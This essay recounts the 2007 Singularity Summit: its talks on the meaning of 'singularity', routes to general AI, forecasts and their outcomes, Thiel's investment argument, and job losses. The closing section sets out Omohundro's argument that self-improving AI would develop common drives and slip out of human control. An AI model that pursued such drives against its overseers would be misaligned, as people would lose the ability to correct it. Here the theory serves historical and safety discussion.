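# The Singularity Summit 2007 in San Francisco

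## What was the 2007 Singularity Summit, and what did its speakers mean by "singularity"?

The Singularity Summit 2007 was a public conference on artificial intelligence and the future of humanity, held on 8 and 9 September 2007 at the Palace of Fine Arts in San Francisco. Its organiser, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), was a non-profit in Palo Alto, California, that studied how to make advanced AI safe. It later renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). SIAI defined the singularity as the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence. Most speakers expected that to come through artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine able to learn and reason across the range of tasks that people can. The AI of 2007 did only one kind of job at a time. The speakers disagreed about what "singularity" covered, and the first two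 talks were largely about that question.

The conference was the second in a series. According to MIRI's archive page *Singularity Summit*, the institute founded the series in 2006 with the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. The Symbolic Systems Program hosted the first summit, a one-day event at Stanford University, and the speakers included the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. In the announcement, which survives as Upcoming's *Singularity Summit at Stanford*, the organisers defined the singularity as an "event horizon" in the predictability of technological development. Once someone creates strong AI or enhances human intelligence, they wrote, present models of the future stop giving reliable answers. The 2007 definition concerns what somebody builds rather than what people can foresee, so a machine that was smarter than any human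 but still behaved fairly predictably could meet it without meeting the 2006 definition.

Tyler Emerson, SIAI's executive director, chaired the 2007 summit. In his press release of 13 August, which he posted as Emerson (2007), *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA*, he argued that the discussion had to widen because only a small group of scientists knew the central issues and people had a temporary chance to influence how advanced AI turned out. He therefore set the ticket price at $50, which covered both days, two lunches and a Saturday reception. He estimated that this kind of event would normally cost hundreds. Thiel, co-founder of PayPal and head of the investment firm Clarium Capital, was master of ceremonies and also gave a talk. He said in the release that people had misused the term "AI" a lot and that the field had produced many disappointments, but that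 anyone who thought nothing important was going on was living in a fantasy.

Emerson listed 17 speakers in August. By early September the summit website listed 18, according to a passage that Stephen Luttrell copied into his blog post *Singularity Summit 2007* (2007). The late additions were the venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson and Kurzweil, who appeared by video link.

| When | Speaker | Talk |
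|---|---|---|
| Saturday morning | Rodney Brooks, MIT and iRobot | The Singularity: A Period Not An Event |
| | Eliezer Yudkowsky, SIAI | Introducing the "Singularity": Three Major Schools of Thought |
| | Barney Pell, Powerset | Pathways to Advanced General Intelligence: Architecture, Development, and Funding |
| | Sam Adams, IBM Research | Superstition and Forgetfulness: Two Essentials for Artificial General Intelligence |
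| | Wendell Wallach, Yale | The Road to Singularity: Comedic Complexity, Technological Thresholds, and Bioethical Broad Jumps |
| Saturday afternoon (probable) | Jamais Cascio, Open the Future | Metaverse Singularity |
| | Stephen Omohundro, Self-Aware Systems | The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence |
| | Peter Voss, Adaptive Artificial Intelligence | Increased Intelligence, Improved Life |
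| | Neil Jacobstein, Teknowledge | Innovative Applications of Early Stage AI |
| | Ben Goertzel, SIAI and Novamente | Nine Years to a Positive Singularity – If We Really, Really Try |
| | Paul Saffo, Stanford | Machines of Loving Grace: Anticipating Advanced AI |
| Sunday (probable) | Peter Norvig, Google | The History and Future of Technological Change |
| | J. Storrs Hall, Institute for Molecular Manufacturing | Asimov's Laws of Robotics – Revised |
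| | Peter Thiel, Clarium Capital | Financial Markets and the Singularity |
| | Charles L. Harper Jr, John Templeton Foundation | Superintelligence, the "Dilemma of Power," and the Transformation of Desire |
| | Steve Jurvetson, venture capitalist | Dichotomy of Designed and Evolutionary Paths to AI Futures |
| | Christine Peterson, Foresight Nanotech Institute | Preparing for Bizarreness: Open Source Physical Security |
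| | James Hughes, Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies | Waiting for the Great Leap…Forward? |
| | Eliezer Yudkowsky, SIAI | The Challenge of Friendly AI (his name for AI whose goals are to benefit people) |
| | Ray Kurzweil, by video link | A Dialogue with Ray Kurzweil |

The table's schedule for Saturday morning is certain because Orban (2007), in *Liveblogging the Singularity Summit 2007*, noted clock times from Thiel's welcome at 9.40 to lunch at 13.30. The rest of the table follows the running order in *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links*, a later index on the forum LessWrong. Two speakers' own websites conflict with that index. Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, dates his talk to 9 September, and Hughes (2007), in *Waiting for the Great Leap…Forward?*, dates his to 8 September.

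The dates given for Hughes's and Omohundro's talks are probably both wrong. Hughes almost certainly spoke on Sunday. He referred back to Jurvetson, Peterson and Cascio, and mentioned something he had not heard discussed "this weekend". A Saturday slot would also mean that the organisers fitted twelve other talks and three panels between 15.00 and his turn, on the day of the evening reception. Omohundro's date is a little less certain, but Saturday afternoon is much more likely than Sunday. He and Voss shared the second panel, and the first panel closed Saturday morning, so a Sunday slot would leave Cascio as the only speaker on Saturday afternoon. An earlier post, *The Singularity Summit 2007* (Omohundro, 2007), gives only the two-day range. The break between the two days is also an inference, placed after Saffo's panel because that divides the programme about evenly.

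### Yudkowsky's three schools

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of SIAI, spoke second on Saturday and tried to clarify the word "singularity". He argued that people who talked about the singularity belonged to three schools of thought, which they kept conflating. He set out the argument in an essay on MIRI's blog, which MIRI (2007) dates to 30 September, three weeks after the talk. Bailey (2007), in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, reported the same three schools from the summit for the magazine *Reason*. Yudkowsky's essay attributes to each school a fairly modest core claim and a bolder strong claim.

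The accelerating-change school holds that people intuitively expect about as much change in the coming decades as they have already lived through. Its core claim is that the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming, because technological advances speed up later ones. Its strong claim is that technological change follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, so forecasters can say with fair precision when a given technology, including AI, will arrive. Yudkowsky placed Kurzweil in this school.

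The event-horizon school comes from the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who had found it hard to write stories about a future with minds greater than human. Its core claim is that human brains have produced all progress so far, so a technology that improves on brains will change the future more fundamentally than new gadgets would. Its strong claim is that nobody can predict a mind smarter than their own. You would have to play chess as well as the computer Deep Blue to know where it will move, so the future after superhuman intelligence is absolutely unpredictable.

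The chess example shows only partial unpredictability, since a weak player can't name Deep Blue's next move but can predict with great confidence that Deep Blue will win. Omohundro's talk made a similar point about self-improving machines. He granted that such a machine sounds extremely unpredictable, but argued that the economics of rational choice lets people foresee a good deal about it. In *Impressions from the Singularity Summit 2007*, Corwin (2007) objected to several speakers' comparison of superhuman AI to a black hole. She pointed out that physicists had arrived at black holes because a model of the universe called for them, whereas nothing in human reality calls for superhuman AI in that way.

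Yudkowsky placed himself in the third school, the intelligence explosion, along with the mathematician I. J. Good, who had argued in 1965 that an ultra-intelligent machine could design still better machines and leave human intelligence far behind. The core claim is that intelligence produces technology, so technology that raises intelligence above the human level creates a positive feedback loop. The strong claim is that this loop behaves like a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement triggering on average more than one further improvement of similar size, and that it quickly produces minds far beyond the human level before physical limits stop it.

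That threshold of one determines whether the process becomes an explosion. If each improvement leads on average to 0.9 others, the series 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on adds up to 10, and the process dies out. At 1.1, the fiftieth round alone contains about 117 improvements, and the total keeps growing. Both cases involve positive feedback, so the core claim is true in both, but only the second is an explosion. In the essay, Yudkowsky gave no measurement to show whether the real figure is above or below one.

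He compared how fast brains and computers process information, and asked the audience to imagine a mind running a million times faster. Bailey quotes him as saying that "you could do one year's worth of thinking every 31 physical seconds", since a year has about 31.6 million seconds. A century of thought would take about 53 minutes. This illustrates what would follow if somebody could run a human-quality mind on such hardware, but it isn't evidence that anybody can. A very fast mind would also still have to wait for slow experiments to finish.

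Yudkowsky didn't think hardware was the main obstacle. According to Orban's notes, he cited Geordie Rose, of the quantum-computing company D-Wave, for the view that 2007 algorithms on 1977 hardware beat 1977 algorithms on 2007 hardware. When asked about computing power, he said a billion operations per second might be enough for an intelligence explosion, but writing the code would take another hundred years' worth of science. If that is roughly right, nobody can use the trend in chip speeds to predict when AI will arrive.

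The schools are logically separate because each can be true while the others are false. Technology could accelerate for centuries without producing a mind smarter than a human. A smarter mind could be unpredictable to people but unable to improve itself. An intelligence explosion could start from one good idea during a period of stagnation. The core claims still support each other, since faster technology brings smarter minds sooner and smarter minds speed up technology.

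The strong claims, however, conflict with one another. A forecaster might describe the year 2099 by extending Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. That forecast contradicts the strong event-horizon claim, which rules out such predictions, and the strong explosion claim, which holds that progress leaves the old curve behind once faster minds are doing the research. Yudkowsky spelled out only those two conflicts, but the event-horizon and explosion claims also conflict with each other. "Intelligence will surge to superhuman levels within a short time" is a prediction about life after smarter minds, so anyone who holds that such a future is absolutely unpredictable cannot accept it.

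He also complained of a fourth meaning, which he called apocalyptism: the vague notion, picked up from blog posts about newspaper articles, that some huge technological event is about to happen. He rejected definitions that contained no argument, such as an older one that placed the singularity at the moment when technology develops fastest. He wrote that the original meaning was Vinge's event horizon and that Vinge had coined the word. The claim about who coined it is not quite right, or at least incomplete. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about ever-accelerating progress that seemed to approach "some essential singularity" in human history. That description already combined the ideas of the first two schools.

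Norvig, Google's director of research, disputed the accelerating-change school's factual claims. He told the audience that world output had grown at a steady 1.6 per cent a year over the past century, with no sign of acceleration, and that life expectancy showed the same pattern. According to Bailey, Kurzweil replied that his projections mostly concerned information technology, and that output figures miss how much better products become. Bailey added the example of an Apple II, which cost $2,275 in 1977, while a vastly more capable iMac cost $1,149 thirty years later. Kurzweil's reply is fair about computers, but it doesn't address life expectancy, and it narrows the claim from technological change in general to one industry.

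Other people at the summit used the word more loosely. Corwin thought that most of the AI people meant the point or period when an AI surpasses humans in some obvious and important way. Hughes, a sociologist, said he saw greater-than-human intelligence every day in organisations, which have memory and intent and reproduce themselves, though he conceded that they might only be at the level of a cockroach or a squalling baby. SIAI's definition is also loose, because people have been creating things that outperform any single human mind for a very long time, and the definition needs to specify what something must be "smarter" at.

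### Brooks: a period, not an event

Rodney Brooks, a professor of robotics at MIT and a founder of the company iRobot, gave the keynote. The blogger goatchurch (2007) quoted long passages of it in *The Panasonic Professor*. Brooks told the audience that he had had nothing to do with SIAI before, so he had looked up its definition of the singularity, which he read out. He accepted that the singularity was possible, and said of general AI, "Notice I said 'when', not 'if'." But he disagreed about the form it would take, as the title of his talk indicated.

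Brooks compared people in 2007 who wondered how a superintelligence would treat them to the Parisians who watched the first hot-air balloon drift over their city in 1783. The Parisians could see that people would fly, but they had no basis for thinking about aircraft noise or crowded skies. Brooks complained that films about the future add one thing to the present world and leave the rest unchanged. He argued that general AI would arrive in a world that decades of other inventions had already changed, so the world of 2007 with one superintelligent being added would never exist.

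Towards the end, Brooks described several scenarios, including household robots that look after the old and brain implants developed from the cochlear implants deaf people already used. He thought many people would have such implants by the time general AI came, so there might be no clear "us" and "them". He said we will be "long gone, but in a positive way". Goatchurch took this to mean that people might not notice the singularity when it happened.

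According to *Google and Continuous Improvement* (2007), a report on the blog Singularity News, Norvig also called the singularity "a period, not a point". He expected steady gains of one or two per cent at a time, with no "rapture" or "big bang".

Brooks's argument works well against lazy scenarios, but it supports gradual change only if implants spread before general AI arrives and the AI improves slowly. If a program went from below human ability to far above it in a month, it would arrive in more or less the world of the month before, and the film-makers would be nearer the truth than he allowed. He largely assumed that the strong explosion claim was false rather than refuting it.

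Brooks dismissed the idea that general AI might emerge by accident. Corwin reports that he thought this about as plausible as accidentally building a 747 in your back yard. Hughes disagreed, and worried that intelligence might evolve unplanned on computer networks. Brooks also said humans might not be clever enough to build general AI. The two bloggers who attended reported his joke about chipmunks differently. In Corwin's account an AI sees humans as chipmunks, while in Orban's someone at the star Tau Ceti is laughing at humans as chipmunks too dim to build general AI.

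Brooks doubted that there would be a single dramatic date, but he readily used exponential curves to make forecasts. His favourite example was the iPod, Apple's portable music player. Lamis (2007), in *[Exclusive] Rodney Brooks Keynote at Singularity Summit*, recorded his formula the same day. It says that $400 buys an iPod with 10 × 2^(year − 2003) gigabytes, so storage doubles every year. For 2013 the formula gives 2^10 × 10, or 10,240 gigabytes, and Brooks predicted that an iPod would then hold the Library of Congress. His slides from a talk about six months later, *Technology and Other Trends*, show the calculation, in which 20 million books as plain text take up about 10,000 gigabytes. For 2020 the formula gives 2^17 × 10, or about 1.3 million gigabytes, which he converted into 819,200 films, more than had ever been made.

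| Year | Brooks's formula | Largest iPod on sale for $400 or less |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 80 GB | 80 GB ($349) |
| 2007 | 160 GB | 160 GB ($349) |
| 2013 | 10,240 GB | 160 GB ($249) |
| 2020 | 1,310,720 GB | 256 GB ($399) |

Brooks's curve fit the data perfectly up to the month of the talk, but then the growth stopped. His forecast was too high by a factor of 64 in 2013 and of about 5,000 in 2020. On later slides, he described one kind of exponential as a free ride on somebody else's. That kind of growth can end when whoever drives it stops, and Apple had no reason to sell a pocket-sized Library of Congress once a phone could fetch any page or film over a wireless network. People could watch more films on their phones than they would ever have time for, but the films were stored elsewhere. Brooks had assumed that one thing would grow while the rest of the world stayed as it was in 2007,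 a mistake he had warned the audience about a few minutes earlier.

Brooks's second curve, for robot vehicles, compared an experimental cart at Stanford's AI laboratory with Stanley, the Stanford car that drove itself across the desert in a 2005 race. The bloggers disagree about the cart's figures. Orban reported that it covered 2 metres in six hours in 1979, while Lamis reported 20 metres in 1978. Brooks's own later slides give 20 metres in six hours in 1979 and 200 kilometres in six hours in 2005. That is a 10,000-fold increase, or 13.3 doublings in 26 years, which matches the doubling every two years that Lamis heard him claim. Starting from 2 metres, the distance would have doubled every 19 months. Either way, two data points can't test whether growth was exponential, since some exponential passes through any two.

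The rest of the keynote was about existing robots and why the world would want more of them. The main reason was that rich countries were ageing and would need machines to do work for which they lacked people. iRobot had sold more than 2.5 million home robots, and the American military had about 5,000 robots in Iraq and Afghanistan, up from none in 2001. Of these, 1,000 were iRobot's PackBots. Brooks also showed films of Kismet, an MIT robot with a cartoonish face that reacts to people's expressions, and argued that robots should respond in ways people find comfortable. Corwin found this funny because Brooks seemed to mean neurotypical people.

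Brooks denied reports that anyone had put machine guns on PackBots. A rival robot, the Talon, did carry a weapon, which a human controlled. Brooks thought it was time to add rules on independent targeting by robots to the Geneva Conventions. An audience member then asked whether it was wise to develop AI for the United States government, which in the questioner's view did not follow those conventions. Brooks answered that scientists had faced this problem since Leonardo da Vinci took military money, and that it was not specific to AI. He said controls could work and cited the ban on biological weapons. He credited that ban to the Geneva Conventions, but the relevant treaties are the Geneva Protocol of 1925 and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. Goatchurch accused Brooks of back-pedalling and said his income depended on not understanding the question.

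## How and when did speakers expect general AI, and what would it do to the economy?

Brooks said that general AI was coming, but he didn't explain how anyone would build it. Several later speakers did. According to Bailey, most of the AI researchers at the summit no longer believed that programmers could specify every detail of a mind by hand. They wanted to fund general AI through better products, raise it like a child, let crowds teach it in a virtual world, or evolve it.

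### Routes to general AI

Barney Pell ran Powerset, a start-up planning a search engine that would read and understand every sentence on the web, and his talk was mostly about money. Corwin (2007), in *More on the Singularity Summit 2007*, reports Pell's view that few companies worked on AGI because the problem is hard, the payoff is uncertain, and a firm with one product line can usually get what it needs from narrow AI. Pell expected this to change once better AI made a real difference to products. Sales would then pay for research, and the research would produce better AI and more sales, which *Liveblogging the Singularity Summit 2007* records as a "virtuous circle". He thought this circle might start with video games, military robots or, as he hoped at Powerset, language.

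This only works if partial progress is profitable. If a half-general machine is no better at any job than a cheap narrow one, no company has a reason to fund the rest of the work. Language was a good choice because a search engine that understands slightly more sentences is slightly more useful.

Sam Adams of IBM Research started from how children grow up, the only known route to human intelligence. His project, Joshua Blue, aimed to build a machine with the abilities of a three-year-old. Adams argued that such a machine needs superstition and forgetfulness. By superstition he meant believing in a pattern before understanding it. Corwin gives the example of a person who presses a button and sees a light come on. After one try, they can't know whether the button turned on the light, but if they remember the coincidence, they can test it.

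Most coincidences mean nothing. A child who notices 1,000 things could link them in 499,500 pairs, so a learner has to forget some links to avoid being overwhelmed. Adams pointed out that a newborn's brain has roughly the same density of neurons as an adult's, but that the connections change, and the brain later breaks many of them. He wanted Joshua Blue to discard false patterns just as aggressively.

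IBM had put the project on hold. Adams said he would rather wait even with full funding, because neither the hardware nor the virtual worlds were good enough yet. His premise is also weaker than it sounds, because childhood shows that one route exists but not that the others fail. Corwin worried that engineers with a single model of childhood might build a working mind and not recognise it, since autistic brains may prune their connections differently from other brains. Bailey also mentions that Marcos Guillen's company, Artificial Development, was trying to copy people more literally by simulating a cortex with 20 billion neurons and 20 trillion connections.

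Ben Goertzel, of SIAI and the company Novamente, also wanted to raise a machine from infancy. He planned to release virtual babies and pets into online worlds such as Second Life, where users would play with them and teach them. UgoTrade's *Artificial General Intelligence in Second Life* (2007) gives his reasons: a virtual body costs far less than a robot, an open world demands more flexibility than a game, and a popular world has a huge number of potential unpaid teachers. IEET's *Nine Years to a Positive Singularity* (2008), a summary of the talk published by Hughes's institute, adds that large numbers of AI researchers could work together in virtual worlds.

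Goertzel also suggested ways to earn income from the agents. Users might buy knowledge for them or send a virtual baby to school, and companies might hire the agents as staff. This would be Pell's circle on a small scale. However, players can only teach an agent what it is already able to learn, so popularity couldn't make up for any weakness in Novamente's learning software.

Steve Jurvetson, the venture capitalist, thought engineers would evolve AI rather than design it. They would generate many variants of a program, keep those that worked best, and repeat the process with variants of those. In November 2007 the blog Infoproc summarized his conclusion that people would understand the process that created such a machine but not how the machine worked. Jurvetson's essay *Technology Design or Evolution?*, in MIT Technology Review, gives the example of a program evolved by the computer scientist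 Danny Hillis, which sorted numbers well but had inscrutable code. Jurvetson drew on Stephen Wolfram's idea that the only way to learn what some computations produce is to run every step. An evolved system is then a black box that people know by its inputs and outputs.

Jurvetson had written in a 2006 post, *The Dichotomy of Design and Evolution*, that people probably wouldn't stop to take the box apart, because code evolves quickly and a better version would exist by the time anyone understood the current one. Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, described a milder case of a system surprising its makers. Google had expected its index simply to reflect the web, but website owners studied what Google did and changed their pages, Google responded, and the two evolved together.

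Neil Jacobstein, of the software company Teknowledge, spoke on innovative applications of early-stage AI. The Stanford forecaster Paul Saffo spoke on anticipating advanced AI. His talk, "Machines of Loving Grace", took its title from Richard Brautigan's 1967 poem about people living in harmony with nature while machines watch over them.

Today's large language models most resemble Jurvetson's route. Their developers repeatedly calculate how to adjust each of billions of numbers to reduce the model's errors, usually without breeding variants. They still understand the training much better than the resulting model. Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), a podcast with MIRI's Nate Soares, uses the words "grown" and "crafted" for the same contrast. Jurvetson was still discussing the subject in an April 2026 Stanford talk, *The difficulty with trying to understand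 how AI works*. He was wrong, or at least too pessimistic, about reverse-engineering, since a research field is now devoted to taking trained models apart to see how they work.

Pell was right about the importance of language and about products paying for research. Goertzel was also right, in a sense, that AI would learn from large numbers of people, though developers mostly collected what people had already written instead of having them teach a parrot. Adams's idea of teaching AI like a child looks furthest from what happened, since a language model trains on thousands of times more words than any child hears.

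### Was progress accelerating?

Norvig didn't expect general AI to arrive suddenly by any route. Part of his evidence was the steady growth of 1.6 per cent a year that he and Kurzweil argued about.

Bailey describes the 1.6 per cent figure as growth in global GDP, while Farber (2007), in *Google co-evolving with the Web*, says Norvig discussed both American GDP and worldwide growth. The figure almost certainly refers to world output per head. Total world output grew by about 3 per cent a year over the twentieth century and population by about 1.4 per cent, which leaves 1.6 per cent per person.

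At 1.6 per cent a year, output grows exponentially, doubling roughly every 44 years and increasing almost fivefold in a century. But this growth doesn't accelerate in the sense Norvig meant, because the rate stays the same. It would accelerate if the rate rose, say to 3.2 per cent, which would cut the doubling time to 22 years. A steeply rising curve therefore doesn't necessarily show that progress is speeding up.

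A century may be too short to settle the matter, though. IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, by the economist Robin Hanson, uses estimates of world output over 7,000 years. Output doubled about every 900 years for most of that time, but within the past few centuries the doubling time fell to about 15 years. Norvig's figures come almost entirely from after that change, so we can't use them to judge whether another one is coming.

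Kurzweil is right that GDP misses improvements in products, but this doesn't show that growth is accelerating. If statisticians miss improvements worth one per cent a year, true growth is 2.6 per cent instead of 1.6, but it is still steady. Mismeasurement can hide an acceleration only if the amount statisticians miss keeps growing, and one comparison between an Apple II and an iMac can't establish that.

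For his second test, Norvig searched Google Scholar for AI papers containing the phrase "unlike previous" and, according to *Google and Continuous Improvement*, found that claims of novelty looked much the same from 1968 onwards. He concluded that the field wasn't on the verge of anything major. But the search mostly measures how researchers advertise their work, which they do whether or not the field is advancing. It could also miss a real breakthrough, which needs only a few papers.

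Norvig also showed that forecasters can be too cautious. In Arthur C. Clarke's 1986 novel *The Songs of Distant Earth*, set 1,500 years in the future, the characters can save only a few billion pages from a doomed Earth. Only one user can search them at a time, and an answer takes tens of seconds. Twenty years after the book came out, Google stored tens of billions of pages and answered tens of thousands of users in tenths of a second.

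Norvig's list of what AGI would need has aged better. He wanted a logic that handles uncertainty, representations that build up in layers (from pixels to lines to faces), learning on top of both, lots of data, continuous updating, and efficiency. Language models have the layers, the learning and the data, but they have no explicit logic of the kind he had in mind, and most stop learning from experience when their training ends.

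### The forecasts and how they turned out

| Speaker | Forecast in September 2007 | Deadline | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voss | AGI, quite likely in under five years | 2012 | Missed |
| Voss | AGI, almost certainly in under ten years | 2017 | Missed |
| Goertzel | A positive singularity in nine years, with enough effort | 2016 | Missed |
| Pell | Natural-language interfaces make a huge difference within five years | 2012 | About ten years early |
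| Kurzweil | Enough computing power to simulate a brain on a $1,000 laptop within 15 years | 2022 | Missed |
| Kurzweil | AI before 2030 | End of 2029 | Open |

Peter Voss, the founder of Adaptive Artificial Intelligence, was the most confident speaker and the most mistaken. Voss (2006) had already written that "no fundamental technology still needs to be invented" and that his own company expected to build general AI in three to six years. But Google researchers did not publish the transformer, the design behind today's language models, until June 2017, three months before his longer deadline ran out. Danaylov (2014) introduced an interview with Voss that covered his "[revised] optimism".

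Goertzel's forecasts consistently pointed to 2016. He gave a talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity" in 2006, said nine years in 2007, and told the 2009 summit that seven were left, as The New Atlantis (2009) reported. The singularity did not happen by 2016, but his forecast is hard to refute because he added the condition "if we really, really try", so he could always answer that nobody tried hard enough.

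Kurzweil's laptop forecast depends on how much computing a brain does. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he estimated about 10^16 calculations a second. A $1,000 laptop in 2022 could do roughly 10^13 at best, so his forecast was too high by a factor of about 1,000. The error mattered less than it might have because companies run large AI models in data centres and people use them over the internet.

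His other date, before 2030, is three years away and looks much more plausible than it did in 2007. General-purpose models now write software and prove theorems. Whether they count as general AI depends on the test. Pell's marker of progress was a machine that could do the jobs high-school students usually get. Many of those jobs involve physical work, such as carrying plates or stacking shelves, which AI does less well than mathematics. Pell also reported a consensus among AI researchers that such a machine would exist within 100 years, a range too wide to be of much use.

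Pell was right that language technology would make a huge difference, but he expected it about a decade too early. Apple put the voice assistant Siri on its phones in 2011, within his five-year forecast, but the huge difference came after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022.

### Cheap goods and machine researchers

Voss gave the most optimistic account of general AI's economic effects. He expected it to cut costs, make products better and safer, and end poverty in developing countries. He asked the audience to imagine AIs equal to 100,000 PhD scientists, working on ageing around the clock. At 168 hours a week, they would put in the hours of some 420,000 people working a normal week of about 40.

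That would surely speed up reading, analysis and the design of experiments, but it would do less to speed up the experiments themselves. A laboratory mouse lives two or three years, so a study of whether a drug extends its life takes about that long, no matter how many scientists there are. Voss's claim about poverty is incomplete for a different reason. Cheap goods help people who have some income, and he didn't explain how people would get an income if machines did their jobs.

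### Thiel's bet

Peter Thiel, the summit's master of ceremonies, asked what an investor should do about all this. His talk, "Financial Markets and the Singularity", makes an argument in five steps:

1. Extremely good and extremely bad futures are both more likely than people think. On a graph of possible futures, the tails are fatter than those of an ordinary bell curve.
2. A singularity will bring either the biggest boom ever or the end of the world.
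3. Nobody can profit from betting on the end of the world. *Peter Thiel Explains How to Invest in the Singularity* (2007) reports his example of somebody who hides gold coins in a forgotten corner of the planet. When the end comes there is nothing left to buy, and a human or a robot has probably taken the gold anyway. So investors have to bet on the good outcome.
4. In that outcome one company or team ends up worth more than everything else put together, as Axios' *How to invest in the singularity* (2017) quotes him. Investors should try to own it, or something that stands in for it.
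5. Nobody knows which company that is, so money floods into one candidate after another, and the world sees manias and busts on an unprecedented scale. Most of the booms are fake, but they can't all be.

Thiel thought this had been going on for 30 years. His examples were Japan in the 1980s, the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, which collapsed in 1998, and the internet. He suggested that March 2000, when internet shares peaked, might have been a peak of clarity rather than insanity, because investors could see that the old economy was doomed.

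The third step is the cleverest, and it is partly right. If a catastrophe would make every investment worthless, its probability shouldn't affect which investment you choose. It can still affect how much you invest, since people who expect the world to end have good reason to spend their money now.

But ruling out doom doesn't establish Thiel's conclusion, because most of the probability may lie between the two extremes. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a wonderful singularity, a 10 per cent chance of doom and an 80 per cent chance that life goes on much as before. Leaving out doom raises the chance of the wonderful outcome only to about 11 per cent. An investor might still want a small stake in it if the payoff were enormous, but wouldn't be forced to take one. The extra money would also be worth less in a world where everyone was rich, and a shareholder would need the winning company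 to keep honouring its shares.

Thiel returned to the middle case at the 2009 summit, where he asked the audience which dangers worried them. The New Atlantis estimated that 10 per cent raised their hands for robots killing humans and 30 per cent for a singularity that takes too long to happen. Thiel said the delay might be the most dangerous scenario. He had left no room for a middle case in 2007, when he concluded that either one of the booms would be real "or the world is going to come to an end".

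His market history is less reliable. American shares lost almost 90 per cent of their value between 1929 and 1932, a worse crash than the one that followed March 2000. He said that the Japanese market in 1989 was worth more than all the others combined, but it was a little under half of the world total. It is hard to see how Long-Term Capital Management, which made heavily leveraged bets on small differences in bond prices, was betting on smarter-than-human intelligence. Letting any boom stand in for the singularity would make all of them seem to confirm the theory.

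Thiel's forecasts in the talk held up fairly well. He listed financial engineering among the booms of the time, and it collapsed within about a year. He guessed that the next real boom would be "none of the above", and the boom in AI shares wasn't on his list. Picking the winner is the hard part. Investment Office's *The peak of the bubble was also in a sense the peak* quotes him acknowledging in 2024 that people in 1999 were right about the internet, but that the specific investments were incredibly hard to make. Somebody who bought the whole Nasdaq index at its peak in March 2000 waited 15 years to break even.

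### Hughes on jobs and income

The sociologist James Hughes took up the question that Voss had left open. He argued that once machines do both physical and intellectual work, not much is left for people to do. Economists usually reply that markets create new jobs. Hughes asked what those jobs would be, and could think only of sex work, psychiatry and writing poetry, which he said don't make "a real human economy".

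Hughes said that the writer Marshall Brain expected 50 per cent unemployment by 2050, and that the National Academy of Sciences had published a paper two weeks earlier predicting 60 per cent by 2030. He thought the 2030 date "way too optimistic". The word "optimistic" fits his view that a life of leisure would be good if people could afford it.

The paper was probably Stuart Elliott's "Projecting the Impact of Computers on Work in 2030", written for a National Academies workshop in 2007. Elliott compared what computers might be able to do by 2030 with what existing occupations require, and estimated that they could displace workers in occupations that account for about 60 per cent of jobs. That isn't a forecast of 60 per cent unemployment, because displaced workers can move to other jobs and employers often take decades to adopt a machine that already works.

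Unemployment in the United States is still in single digits in late 2026, and even in the Great Depression it peaked at about 25 per cent. Hughes's version of the claim will almost certainly be wrong in 2030, as he expected. Elliott's version is harder to judge because it concerns what computers can do rather than how many people are out of work. The unemployment rate is also a poor measure of the future Hughes wanted, because it counts only people looking for work and could stay low even if most adults had happily stopped working.

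As a remedy, Hughes proposed that governments take part of what robots produce and pay it to everyone as a general social wage, and that people renegotiate how education, work and retirement fit together. A social wage could be needed even if jobs didn't disappear altogether. If machines did everything better, people might still find work wherever machine time was scarce, but the pay could be too low to live on. Collecting the money is the harder problem, because if Thiel was right that one company would be worth more than everything else put together, a government would have to tax an organisation far richer than itself.

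## What dangers did speakers see, and how did they propose to make AI safe?

Hughes's social wage would only work if people still controlled the robots. Stephen Omohundro, the founder of Self-Aware Systems, gave the summit's most detailed argument that people might lose that control. In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, Omohundro (2007) argued that self-improving systems, which understand their own workings and can change them to perform better, would develop the same few goals, whatever their makers had built them to do.

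### Omohundro's four drives

Omohundro started from the economists' model of a rational agent. The agent has a utility function, which scores possible futures by how much the agent prefers them, and a set of probabilities, which express its beliefs. It calculates each action's expected utility by multiplying the score of every possible result by that result's probability and adding up the products. It then takes the action with the highest expected utility. People often don't behave like this, but Omohundro thought advanced AI would, because any other way of choosing wastes resources.

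Everything an agent does, including thinking, uses space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do useful work). Omohundro called anything that uses these up for no benefit a vulnerability. His example was a person who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. Each leg of the trip looks like an improvement, so he drives all three, covers roughly 90 miles and ends up where he started, with the same reason to set off again. No utility function fits these preferences, because it would have to score Berkeley above San Francisco, San Francisco above Palo Alto, and Palo Alto above Berkeley.

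Inconsistent beliefs are costly too. Suppose a gambler gives each horse in a two-horse race a 60 per cent chance of winning. He'll pay up to 60 cents for a ticket that returns $1 if the first horse wins, and the same for a ticket on the second. If he buys both at that price, he spends $1.20 and gets back $1, whichever horse wins.

Animals have vulnerabilities too. Omohundro remembered a bird that attacked its reflection in his family's car bumper for hours and came back every day for a month. Evolution would remove that habit only if birds lived among shiny bumpers for generations. A self-improving system could look for its weaknesses before it ran into them, and would have a reason to fix each one. Omohundro's theorem is that an agent with no vulnerabilities must maximise expected utility. From this he derived four drives, subgoals that help with almost any final goal.

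The efficiency drive leads a system to balance its parts. If enlarging the heart slightly would help a body more than enlarging the lungs, the heart should get some of the lungs' space, until extra space for either would help the body equally. Omohundro applied the same rule to memory. A system should keep its most useful memories in full, such as what it learned about tigers, compress less useful ones, and discard memories of experiences that will never recur. Adams had wanted his machine to forget for much the same reason.

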